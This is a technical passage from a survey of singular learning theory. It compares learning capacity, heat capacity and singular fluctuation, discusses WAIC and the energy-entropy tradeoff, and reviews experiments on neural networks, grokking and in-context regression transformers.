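In the second example, the unknown mean must be an integer, and each observation has variance 15. The standard error of the sample mean is 3.9 for one observation and 0.1 for 1,500. While the standard error is much larger than 1, the restriction to integers makes no difference and the capacity is ½ per dimension. The capacity falls to zero once the standard error is much smaller than 1, because the data then identify the correct integer almost with certainty. The volume law also gives λ = 0 if the prior gives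 the true integer a positive probability, because the prior mass of near-optimal parameters then stops shrinking.

The third example is singular. The data are lifetimes from a mixture of two substances that decay at different rates, and the model's three free parameters are the two rates and a proportion. For 100 observations from an equal mixture with rates 1 and 10, LaMont and Wiggins calculated a capacity of 1.5, which is d/2. When all the data came from the substance with rate 1, the capacity was 0.61. They explain that one rate then effectively describes the whole model, which would give a capacity of about ½.

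That explanation is only roughly right. Near the point where both rates equal the true one, K behaves like c² + a²b⁴, where c is the error in the average rate, a is the proportion of the second substance and b is the difference between the rates. The learning coefficient for a bounded, positive prior is therefore ½ + ¼ = ¾. The capacity should approach ¾ as the sample grows, a value that no whole number of ordinary parameters would give.

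The capacity can also exceed d/2. For observations distributed uniformly between 0 and an unknown endpoint, LaMont and Wiggins find C = 1 at every sample size, although the model has only one parameter and d/2 is therefore 1/2. This case corresponds to the linear energy in the last row of the first table. They propose calling a model "sloppy" if its capacity is below d/2, so that the definition depends on prediction and does not change with the choice of coordinates.

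### Capacity measured on neural networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, applied the definition to trained networks. For each of about 15 sample sizes they trained 100 networks on different subsets of the data and from different starting points, then measured their average loss on held-out examples. They fitted a curve to these losses and differentiated it to obtain the capacity. The results at the largest sample sizes were:

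| Network | Data | Weights | Capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Handwritten digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| ALLCNN | Small color photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide-ResNet | Small color photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent network | Text | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
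| LSTM | Text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

Equipartition would give 50 percent in every row. Even with the large uncertainties, the measured capacities are far lower. On artificial data, the capacity of one architecture fell from 1,117 to 70 as the inputs became concentrated in fewer dimensions. Networks with lower capacity tended to have lower test loss on the images, but not on the text.

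It is less clear that these numbers are learning coefficients. Chen and colleagues argue that the capacity equals the learning coefficient for large samples. Their derivation assumes predictions averaged over a Bayesian posterior, but they averaged the losses of separate networks. In the normal-mean model, predicting with a single parameter drawn from the posterior gives about twice the error of averaging predictions over the posterior, so averaging losses would give a capacity near 1 instead of ½. When Chen and colleagues drew approximate posterior samples, they obtained much larger capacities than with ordinary training.

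They also report that capacity levels off at both small and large sample sizes. They mainly fitted a sigmoid, which always has a plateau at each end, although they say that a polynomial gave similar estimates. Two of the networks, ALLCNN and the LSTM, showed no plateau at large sample sizes. The definition of capacity does not guarantee a plateau. If the excess test loss falls as 1/√n, for instance, the capacity grows as √n and never levels off.

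Later work has mostly used the local estimator, which needs one trained network and one sampling run instead of 100 networks at each sample size. *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes learning capacity as a finite-sample version of the learning coefficient. But learning capacity describes how quickly a training procedure improves with more data, while the local estimate describes the loss around one set of weights.

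### Does λ count degrees of freedom?

Equipartition assigns ½ to each quadratic direction, which suggests reading 2λ as the number of parameters that the data determine. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* calls 2λ the "local effective dimension". This interpretation is exact if the best parameters form a smooth surface and the loss is quadratic in every direction that leaves it. Directions along the surface then add nothing to λ and each direction away from it adds ½, so 2λ is the number of directions away from the surface.

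The same paper proves that this happens in networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation, provided their units are in general position. A unit with d inputs and p outputs has d + p weights, but scaling its input weights up and its output weights down to compensate leaves the function unchanged. Each unit therefore adds (d + p − 1)/2 to λ, until the network can represent every function of this type. A network with 22 inputs, 11 outputs and 10 hidden units has 330 weights, and its λ is 160. The weights can change the function in 2λ = 320 independent ways.

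At other singularities, 2λ does not count the parameters that the data determine. For K = w⁴, 2λ is ½, even though the data determine the one parameter, at a slower rate in n than in a regular model. For the three-parameter network 2λ is 3/2, and for the network with output a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) and a true output of zero it is 4/3.

Even when 2λ is a whole number, it need not correspond to particular parameters. For a²b², 2λ is 1. When a is large in a posterior sample, the data constrain b to be close to zero and leave a almost free, and when b is large the roles are reversed. Deleting either weight as "inactive" would therefore change the model.

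## 2017 to 2026: heat capacity set against singular fluctuation

In physics, heat capacity is proportional to the variance of a system's energy. LaMont and Wiggins included heat capacity in their 2017 dictionary, with minus the total log-likelihood as the energy. Singular learning theory has another variance, the singular fluctuation ν, which determines how much worse a model predicts new data than the data it learned from. Watanabe defined ν by summing the posterior variances of each data point's log-likelihood. Two papers published between December 2025 and March 2026 identified ν with the heat capacity. The two quantities coincide in regular models that contain the true distribution, but generally not in other models.

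### Four errors and two constants

The two standard ways to predict from a posterior are the Bayes method, which averages p(x|w) over the posterior, and the Gibbs method, which draws a single parameter from it at random. Each method has a generalization error on new data and a training error on the sample. In 2007 Watanabe studied all four errors, measured relative to the true distribution. If the model contains that distribution, their averages multiplied by n converge to the limits in the table.

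| Error | Limit of n × average | Mean w, β = 1 | Mean w³, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization | (λ − ν)/β + ν | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Bayes training | (λ − ν)/β − ν | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| Gibbs generalization | λ/β + ν | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Gibbs training | λ/β − ν | 0 | −0.11 |

The last two columns are for normal distributions with variance 1 and a true mean of 0. If the parameter is the mean itself, λ and ν are both ½. If the mean is w³, λ is 1/6, and numerical integration gives ν ≈ 0.28. A negative training error means the method fits the sample better than the true distribution does.

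The four limits depend on only two constants. Eliminating them leaves two relations, which Watanabe called equations of state:

Bayes generalization − Bayes training = 2β (Gibbs training − Bayes training)

Gibbs generalization − Gibbs training = 2β (Gibbs training − Bayes training)

In physics, an equation of state such as the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. Watanabe's relations likewise hold whatever singularities the model has, so they give no information about those singularities. In the w³ column, both sides of each relation are 0.56.

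Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, extended the relations to regular models that do not contain the true distribution. In these models, λ is still d/2, but

ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹)

Here J is the Hessian of the population loss at the best parameter w₀, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I is the average of the products of first derivatives of log p(x|w), taken at w₀, over the true distribution. If the model contains the true distribution, I equals J and ν is d/2.

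### Why ν cancels at β = 1

The Bayes generalization error contains ν twice, with opposite signs. The posterior partly fits the noise in the sample, which adds ν/n to the loss of a typical posterior parameter on new data. Averaging predictions over the posterior lowers the loss by ν/(βn), which is half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood ratio f(x, w). The net contribution is ν(1 − 1/β)/n, which is zero only at β = 1.

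In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ = ν and the limit is d/2 at every temperature, which hides the cancellation. It becomes visible in a misspecified model, such as one that assumes the observations have variance 1 when their true variance is 4, with only the mean unknown. Then I = 4 and J = 1, so ν = 2 while λ is still ½.

n times the Bayes generalization error, measured from w₀, tends to 0.5 at β = 1, to 1.25 at β = 2 and to −1 at β = ½. At β = ½ the averaged prediction is better than that of any single parameter. A wider posterior gives a broader prediction, which helps because the model's own variance is too small.

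### WAIC

Using the equations of state requires an estimate of ν. Watanabe's functional variance is

V = Σ (posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w))

The average of V over datasets tends to 2ν/β. The Bayes generalization error exceeds the Bayes training error by about 2ν/n on average, so adding βV/n to the training loss corrects for the difference. The corrected loss is the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which can be calculated from one set of posterior samples. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the average of V is d at β = 1, so the average correction is d/n, the same as in the Akaike information criterion.

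Watanabe (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation differ at β = 1 only by a term of order 1/n². Watanabe tested this on a network with three inputs, three outputs and three tanh hidden units, which has 18 weights. The data were 100 sets of 200 examples, generated by a network with one hidden unit. Measured relative to the true distribution, the generalization error averaged 0.0264, WAIC 0.0278 and cross-validation 0.0298.

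The deviance information criterion, an older method, averaged −35.1 in the same experiment. It evaluates the model at the posterior mean of the parameters, which in a singular model may be far from every good parameter. For example, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the network's output unchanged, but averaging the two versions sets those weights to zero.

WAIC is accurate on average but can be misleading for a single dataset. Watanabe proved that at β = 1 the generalization error and the cross-validation error add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms. Since 2λ/n is the same for every dataset, a sample with an unusually low cross-validation error has an unusually high generalization error. In the experiment, the correlation between WAIC and the generalization error was −0.87.

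### Heat capacity as an estimate of λ

Heat capacity is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. Since T = 1/β, a derivative in T is −β² times a derivative in β. As β increases, the posterior average of nL_n falls at a rate equal to its posterior variance. The heat capacity is therefore

C = β² × (posterior variance of nL_n)

In the normal-mean model with a flat prior, the energy above its minimum is n(w − x̄)²/2. Its variance is 1/(2β²), so the heat capacity C is ½ at every temperature. If the energy is the population loss and the multiplicity is 1, nK has a gamma distribution in large samples with variance λ/β², so C = λ.

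With real data, the sample noise also affects C. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, showed that C still converges to λ if β = c/log n for a constant c. The argument starts from Watanabe's expansion of the average energy at these temperatures:

nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + (a random term of order 1/√β)

Differentiating with respect to β and multiplying by −β² leaves λ plus a random term of order √β, or 1/√(log n), so the error shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. If the modeler simulates data from a chosen true distribution, averaging C over m datasets divides its variance by m.

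Imai fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single one, for which λ is ¾, and repeated this 1,000 times at each sample size:

| n | C at β = 1/log n | C at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.835 | 0.866 |
| 200 | 0.807 | 0.837 |
| 1,000 | 0.764 | 0.786 |

At n = 1,000, the standard deviation of a single estimate was 0.14 at β = 1/log n and 0.27 at β = 1. Imai also tried Watanabe's method of comparing the average energy at two temperatures. When the two values of β differed by only 0.1/log n, the standard deviation was 0.89 and some estimates were negative.

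For reduced-rank regression, where λ is known exactly, all 15 of Imai's averaged estimates were within 2.5 percent of the true values. Unlike the two-temperature estimate, the heat capacity cannot be negative, but noisy loss measurements inflate it in large networks.

Imai also used the estimates to choose the number of classes in a mixture model of cormorant sightings. The resulting criterion selected three classes, while WBIC and the ordinary Bayesian information criterion, which uses d/2 in place of λ, selected two.

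### The specific-heat claim

Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, argues that ν is exactly the curvature of the free energy with respect to β, and therefore the statistical counterpart of specific heat. The curvature of log Z is the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. To connect this variance to ν, the proof equates it with the sum of the variances of the individual data points' log-likelihoods, which is correct only if the covariances between them sum to zero.

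The problem already appears with two observations, −1 and 1, when the model is normal with unknown mean w and variance 1 and the prior is flat. The posterior then has mean 0 and variance ½. Apart from a constant, the two log-likelihoods are −(1 + w)²/2 and −(1 − w)²/2. Each has a posterior variance of 0.625, for a total of 1.25. But the sum of the log-likelihoods is −1 − w², which has a variance of only 0.5. Increasing w improves the fit to one observation and worsens the fit to the other, so much of the variation cancels.

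The same thing happens in larger samples. At the center of the posterior, the slopes of the separate log-likelihoods add up to zero, so they contribute to V but not to the variance of the total. In the normal-mean model with a flat prior and n = 100, V averages 0.995 and the variance of the total is exactly 0.5. The difference comes from the 9,900 covariances between different data points, which average about −0.00005 each.

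Plummer's formula gives ν as half the variance of the total, which is ¼ in this model. The correct value is ½, and the paper itself gives d/2 for regular models. The formula also has the wrong sign, because the second derivative of −log Z with respect to β is minus the variance.

Dropping the factor of one half and equating ν with the heat capacity is correct for the normal-mean model, where both are ½, but not for the misspecified example, even though that model is regular. With a true variance of 4, the per-point variances add up to about 4 and ν is 2, while the heat capacity is still ½.

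Plummer's experiments used a mixture of two normal distributions and a reduced-rank regression, each with 200 training points and seven values of β from 0.25 to 2. In the mixture, the estimated ν and the posterior variance of the share of points assigned to the first component both fell smoothly as β rose. In the regression, the estimated ν fell together with the variances of the matrix's overall size and effective rank.

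These results do not distinguish ν from the heat capacity. The fitted mixture had as many components as the true one, and the fitted regression had the true rank. The best parameters therefore form isolated points or a smooth surface, and the loss is quadratic in every direction away from them. This makes the large-sample values of λ, ν and the heat capacity equal at every temperature. All three are 1.5 for the mixture and 12.5 for the regression.

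The decline in the published curves has a simpler explanation. Plummer's estimator is β²V/2, whereas Watanabe's ν is the limit of βV/2. In large samples from these models, V is proportional to 1/β, so Plummer's formula should rise with β. The published curves instead fall, as V alone would. In a regular model, the posterior variances of most other quantities also fall as 1/β, so it is not surprising that they decline along with the curves.

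The experiments support the equation of state. Across independently generated datasets, the gap between training and generalization error matched 2ν/n to within sampling error.

The second paper, *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026), lists the heat capacity separately from the WAIC term but still describes ν as the curvature of the free energy. Its main identity is correct and more general. When β changes, the posterior average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the total log-likelihood.

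In that paper, Plummer also looks for reorganizations of the posterior, such as a network ceasing to use some of its hidden units. The experiments, which Plummer calls illustrative, measure β times the posterior variance of a structural quantity and find peaks in a mixture, a reduced-rank regression and a network with ten hidden units. A peak can occur without any reorganization. In the normal-mean model with a standard normal prior and a sample mean of 0, β times the variance of w² is 2β/(1 + βn)². This peaks at β = 1/n, where the prior and the data have equal influence, but the posterior is a normal distribution at every temperature.

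### How the heat capacity depends on ν

Watanabe's formula for the Gibbs training error gives the correct relation. Multiplied by n, this error is the average energy measured from w₀, which tends to

λ/β − ν(β)

where ν(β) indicates that ν can depend on temperature. Differentiating in β and multiplying by −β² gives the average heat capacity:

C = λ + β²ν′(β)

Watanabe used this step at β = 1 in 2010, and Imai stated the result, λ + ν′(1), explicitly. The formula for other temperatures follows in the same way. The derivation assumes that the derivative of the limit equals the limit of the derivatives, which does not follow from convergence of the average energy alone.

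In a regular model, ν does not depend on β, so C = λ = d/2 whether or not the model contains the true distribution. In a singular model, C also approaches λ as β goes to 0, provided that ν′ stays bounded. This is why Imai's estimator works at β = 1/log n, while the same variance at β = 1 is generally biased.

The normal distribution with mean w³ allows an exact check. Let y = √n w³ and ξ = √n x̄. The energy relative to the true mean is y²/2 − ξy, and a flat prior on w gives y a density proportional to |y|^(−2/3). Since ξ has a standard normal distribution at every n, the average heat capacity does not depend on the sample size, and the relation holds without exchanging any limits. Numerical integration gives:

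| β | λ | Heat capacity | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.257 | 0.278 |
| Limit as β → ∞ | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At high temperature, the posterior is wide compared with the noise, and the flat minimum at w = 0 determines the heat capacity. At low temperature, the posterior concentrates around the w that best fits the sample. That w is almost never 0, so the loss around it is quadratic and the heat capacity is ½.

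Watanabe's experiment with the tanh network estimated λ ≈ 5.6, ν ≈ 7.9 and ν′ ≈ 3.6 at β = 1, which gives a heat capacity of about 9.2. The averages in the paper imply that the per-point variances add up to 15.8 and that the variance of the total is 9.3. The estimate of ν′ appears to come from this same variance of the total, so the agreement between 9.2 and 9.3 is not an independent test.

Mistakenly replacing V in WAIC with the variance of the total would lower the tanh network's average WAIC from 0.0278 to about −0.005, which would mean that the network predicts better than the true distribution. A modified deviance information criterion uses twice the variance of the total. This is correct in regular models that contain the truth, where V averages d and the variance of the total is d/2. For the tanh network, this criterion averaged 0.0415, while the actual error was 0.0264.

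### More data and lower temperature

Halving β and halving n gave the normal-mean model different free energies, because a different sample has a different empirical loss. Derivatives in β and n differ for the same reason. With energy measured from w₀, the average free energy at β = 1 gives

- n × (increase from one more observation) → λ
- β × (derivative in β) → λ − ν

As n grows, n times the Bayes generalization error tends to λ, and n times the Gibbs training error tends to λ − ν. In the normal-mean model with a standard normal prior, n = 100 and β = 1, n times the derivative of the expected free energy with respect to n is 0.490, treating n as continuous. The derivative with respect to β is −0.005. With the population free energy, ½ log(1 + βn), both quantities would be 0.495.

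The difference arises because a new observation contains noise that the posterior has not fitted. Raising β only gives more weight to the observations already in the sample, each of which has an average excess loss of (λ − ν)/n. On average, a parameter drawn from the posterior has a loss 2ν/n higher on a new observation than on an old one. Averaging the prediction over the posterior reduces the loss on the new observation by ν/n, which leaves an excess of λ/n. In spin-glass terms, increasing n adds quenched disorder, while changing β leaves it unchanged.

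The second derivatives differ too. LaMont and Wiggins's learning capacity, defined with 1/n as the temperature, tends to λ if the generalization error follows the λ/n law smoothly. The heat capacity at β = 1 tends to λ + ν′(1). For the w³ model the values are 0.167 and 0.257, and for the tanh network they are about 5.6 and 9.2. Both quantities could reasonably be called a "heat capacity", but an estimate of one is not an estimate of the other.

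### The spin-glass counterpart of ν

Spin glass theory has a closer analogue of ν. Physicists compare two arrangements of the same magnet by their overlap, which is the average over all spins of the product of the spin's two values. Arrangements sampled independently with the same frozen interactions are called replicas. Two replicas overlap to the extent that the interactions push each spin in a particular direction.

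For a statistical model, define the overlap of parameters w and w′ as the average of f(x, w)f(x, w′) over new observations x. Its posterior average for two independent draws is the two-replica overlap. The self-overlap is the posterior average of the overlap of a parameter with itself. Their difference is the posterior variance of f(x, w), averaged over x. For large n, therefore,

2ν = βn × (average self-overlap − average two-replica overlap)

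At β = 1, the quantity 2ν is n times the gap. Watanabe's 2007 proof also shows that, when the model contains the true distribution, the Gibbs generalization error is asymptotically half the self-overlap and the Bayes generalization error is half the two-replica overlap.

| Model at β = 1 | n × self-overlap | n × two-replica overlap | Gap, 2ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean w | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean w³ | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

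In the normal-mean model, the two-replica overlap comes entirely from the shared noise. Both draws come from a posterior centered on the sample mean, and the square of the sample mean averages 1/n. If the posterior used the population loss instead, it would be centered at 0 and the overlap would be zero.

For spins that take the values +1 and −1, the self-overlap is 1. If q is the two-replica overlap, β(1 − q) is the average response of a spin to a small magnetic field applied to that spin alone. The functional variance V measures a similar local response. If each data point had its own exponent βᵢ on its likelihood, the posterior average of log p(Xᵢ|w) would increase with βᵢ at a rate equal to its posterior variance. V is the sum of these rates over the data points. The heat capacity measures the response when all the exponents change together, so it also includes the effect of each point's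 exponent on the fit to every other point.

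## 2018 to 2026: the energy-entropy tradeoff as an explanation of simplicity bias

A network with more weights than training examples can fit the examples in many ways, yet training often finds a solution that also works on new data. Many researchers attribute this to a simplicity bias, a tendency to favor simple functions over complicated ones that fit equally well or slightly better. The free energy suggests a possible mechanism, since most of the posterior can lie near a solution with a higher loss if enough prior mass surrounds it. Haussler and colleagues had already balanced energy against entropy in this way in their error bounds for finite classes of functions. In a singular model, the learning coefficient replaces their count of functions.

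### Free energies of competing regions

Divide the parameter space into regions that do not overlap, and let Z_k be the integral of φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) over region k. The evidence Z is the sum of all the Z_k, and the posterior probability of region k is Z_k/Z. With F_k = −log Z_k, the posterior odds of region A against region B are exp(F_B − F_A). All of this is exact. The approximation comes from applying Watanabe's expansion to each region separately:

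F_k ≈ nL_k + λ_k log n + c_k

Here L_k is the lowest population loss in the region, λ_k is the region's own learning coefficient, and c_k stands for the remaining terms.

Suppose that A is more degenerate and B is more accurate. Let ΔL = L_A − L_B and Δλ = λ_B − λ_A, which are both positive. If the remaining terms are equal, the two free energies cross where nΔL = Δλ log n, or

n/log n = Δλ/ΔL

For n ≥ 3, the left-hand side increases with n, so A has more posterior mass than B before the crossing and less after it. If Δλ = 5 and ΔL = 0.01, then Δλ/ΔL = 500 and the crossing is near n = 4,170.

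| n | Energy in favor of B | Entropy in favor of A | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for B |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 10²³ to 1 for B |

The posterior moves from A to B over a narrow range of n, which resembles a first-order phase transition. The value of n at which this happens depends on the dataset. If both solutions are normal distributions with variance 1 and B is the true one, the total energy difference at n = 4,170 has a standard deviation of about 9 nats, which can shift the transition by roughly 1,000 observations in either direction.

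In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dmitry Vaintrob gives an example of what the regions might contain. A program that conjugates French verbs can include only the regular rules or also include exceptions. Suppose an irregular verb turns up once in 1,000 observations, and learning it reduces the loss by 2 nats each time and adds 1 to λ. Then ΔL = 0.002 and the ratio is again 500. By n = 4,170, the verb has appeared about four times, and the total reduction in loss begins to outweigh the penalty for the larger λ.

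For large n, entropy can determine which solution is more probable only when their losses are nearly equal, because A is more probable only if ΔL is below Δλ(log n)/n. With Δλ = 5, this limit is 0.0046 at n = 10,000 and 0.00007 at n = 1,000,000. If the losses are exactly equal, the odds for A grow as n to the power Δλ, so even a difference of ½ in λ gives odds of 1,000 to 1 at n = 1,000,000.

The posterior favors the worse predictor for a while, as in the earlier comparison of regions by generalization error. In the example with Δλ = 5, it does so from n = 500 until the crossing.

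### Flat minima

The argument became popular in deep learning as a claim about the width of minima. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, responded to the discovery that large networks can memorize images with random labels. They reproduced the effect in logistic regression, a linear model, using 785 parameters and 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With weak regularization, the model memorized random labels perfectly. They then compared the Bayesian evidence for this model and for a null model that gives both digits equal probability. The null model had higher evidence at every strength of regularization when the labels were random, but the trained model had higher evidence over a range of strengths when it was given the true labels. In that case, the evidence for the trained model peaked at the strength that gave the lowest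 test loss.

Smith and Le approximated the evidence by

−log Z ≈ C(w\*) + ½ Σ log(hᵢ/a)

where C is the regularized total training loss, the hᵢ are its curvatures at the minimum w\*, and a is the strength of the regularization. The sum is minus the logarithm of MacKay's Occam factor, and it is small for a broad minimum.

Since C is a sum over the data, each hᵢ grows in proportion to n, so every curved direction adds ½ log n plus a constant. Isolated minima of a regular model all have the same number of curved directions, so their widths affect only the constant term. A minimum that is 100 times less curved in one direction gains 2.3 nats, whether n is 1,000 or 1,000,000. In a singular model, one solution can have fewer constrained directions than another, and its advantage grows with log n.

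Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, let the number of parameters N grow in proportion to n. Their free energy per example is

u + (N/n)(h − s)

where u is the average training error, h is a penalty on large weights, and s is minus half the average log-curvature. The ratio N/n acts as a temperature. With ten parameters per example, a minimum whose s is 0.01 higher can have a training error 0.1 higher and still tie. Entropy does not fade in this limit as the data accumulate, because the number of parameters grows too. For a fixed model it fades as (log n)/n.

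Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a network with 1,320 parameters that learned to tell airplanes from automobiles using 500 small images. Over 50 runs, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, found minima with a higher average s than a method with uncorrelated noise of the same size did. Minima with higher s also tended to have lower test error. But about a tenth of the curvatures were negative, and the team discarded every curvature smaller in magnitude than the most negative one. They acknowledged that flat directions need a better measure. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues objected that the normal approximation behind s is invalid for neural networks.

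A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues casts doubt on entropy as the cause of good generalization. In linear networks with 10 inputs and 5 training examples, s again correlated with test error. When the initial weights of the two layers had very different sizes, that correlation weakened, but the correlation between weight size and test error did not change. In ordinary training, where the layers start in balance, s mostly reflects the size of the weights.

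### Functions with large volumes

Other researchers measured the total prior probability of the weights that produce a given function, without using curvature. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported that networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

A single unit is small enough for an exact calculation. Let the unit answer yes when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, where each input is +1 or −1 and the bias b and both weights have standard normal priors. It answers yes to everything when b exceeds |w₁| + |w₂|, and it copies the first input when w₁ exceeds |b| + |w₂|. Working out the volumes gives these shares:

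| Function | Number of such functions | Prior share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or depends on one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| Depends on both inputs, such as "and" | 8 | 4.4% |
| Yes when the inputs differ, or when they match | 2 | 0 |

As in exhaustive learning, noiseless data rule out the functions that disagree with them, and the remaining functions keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the data label both input pairs with x₁ = +1 as yes. Then "always yes" and "copy the first input" each have a posterior probability of 36 percent, and the two remaining functions, which use both inputs, each have 14 percent.

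The learning coefficient λ does not affect this selection. Each function has a positive volume, so its λ is 0, and the advantage of a simple function over "and" is 0.90 nats at every sample size. Volume-based accounts and the λ log n argument are therefore different explanations, although both refer to the size of a region in parameter space.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020) examines whether ordinary training produces functions with probability proportional to their volumes, and concludes that it almost does. Wang and Murfet cite the paper as partial support for their own argument, but describe the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

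### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues tested the crossing formula most directly. Their network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs all six. Each input's two weights define an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The network represents all six inputs when the polygon is a hexagon, but ignores one when it is a pentagon.

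| Solution | λ | Loss | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more parameters. With the constants included, the formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the plain pentagon at n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and classified the samples by shape. In these samples, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

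The agreement is impressive for an asymptotic formula, but it holds only if the sampler used the full squared error. The calculation uses the full squared error as the energy, while the paper's probability model has half the squared error in its exponent. With that model, the same formula would put the crossing at about 1,320.

Some solutions never dominate. By the same formula, the pentagon with the positive bias does not match the plain pentagon until n is about 1,590, and by then the hexagon is far ahead of both. In general, if the constants are equal, a solution can dominate only if no straight line between two other solutions passes below it on a plot of loss against λ.

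Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD. The loss plateaued at the values of known polygons and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated local learning coefficient rose at each drop. But they never saw the change from pentagon to hexagon during training, although it was the clearest one in the posterior. They proposed that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition, but not the reverse. The missing transition is consistent with this hypothesis, but it means we cannot infer from a crossing in the free energies that training will make the same change.

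### Transformers that learn the general method first

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the tradeoff to transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each transformer reads 16 pairs (x, y), where y is a noisy weighted sum of the eight components of x, and predicts each y from the earlier pairs. The weights are hidden from the transformer and define a task. Each training sequence uses a single task. For most networks, it comes from a fixed set of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, while the others train on an unlimited supply of tasks.

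Two methods do well. A network can memorize the M tasks and work out which one the sequence is using, which gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Or it can use ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks. As M increases, the loss gap between them shrinks, while memorizing should become more complex. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected three kinds of behavior:

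- With few tasks, memorizing has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so training goes straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, ridge regression has the lower λ but the higher loss, so training approaches it first and leaves later.
- With many tasks, the loss gap is so small that training stays with ridge regression.

The transformers behaved this way. For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialized. For M of 362 or more, the networks came close to ridge regression and stayed there. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks also rose with M, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the M at which the temporary general solution began to appear.

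The match in λ is the best evidence here, because the loss curves do not guarantee it. But the test is qualitative, since Carroll and colleagues substituted training time for sample size and did not predict the step at which a network would switch. They measured λ only for fully trained networks, and above M = 32 the estimate for memorizing networks unexpectedly stopped rising. Under the Bayesian argument, memorizing must eventually become the preferred solution at every finite M, yet some networks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues did not firmly establish whether those networks needed more training or more capacity, or whether training follows a different rule.

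### Grokking

Grokking is a change in the opposite direction, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later begins to generalize. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40 percent of the 2,809 possible pairs. Grokking occurred in 168 of them. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the delay before generalization grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between the memorizing and the generalizing network, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reaction rates.

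The fitted line had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as consistent with the hypothesis, but it explained little of the variation (R² was low). The sign of the slope is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the change in free energy as the earlier value minus the later one, which is positive when free energy drops, but then calls it negative. A repeat with 60 networks of the polygon type was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method of detecting transitions.

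Even a close fit to the Arrhenius law would have revealed little about the energy-entropy tradeoff, because the rate in that law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states themselves. Lakkapragada lists estimating barriers as future work. The sample size also stays at about 1,124 throughout the experiment, so growth in n cannot change which solution has the lower free energy during training. If the generalizing solution has the lower free energy at that n, the Bayesian argument explains why it is preferred, but not why training takes so long to reach it.

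### Choosing between two rules for brackets

Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* compares two solutions with no energy difference between them. Its transformers learn to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but nests them wrongly. A network can therefore reach perfect accuracy on these data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted sequences show which rule it learned, since a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that only counts accepts them.

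If both rules fit the data perfectly, the free energies differ only through λ and the constants. Wang and Murfet measured how extra weight on each training sequence would change the local learning coefficient of each solution. They used the results to design two new datasets, and trained 100 networks on each of the three:

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
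| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are almost nested | Raise λ of the nesting rule | 0.004 |
| More sequences with almost equal counts | Raise λ of the counting rule | 0.497 |

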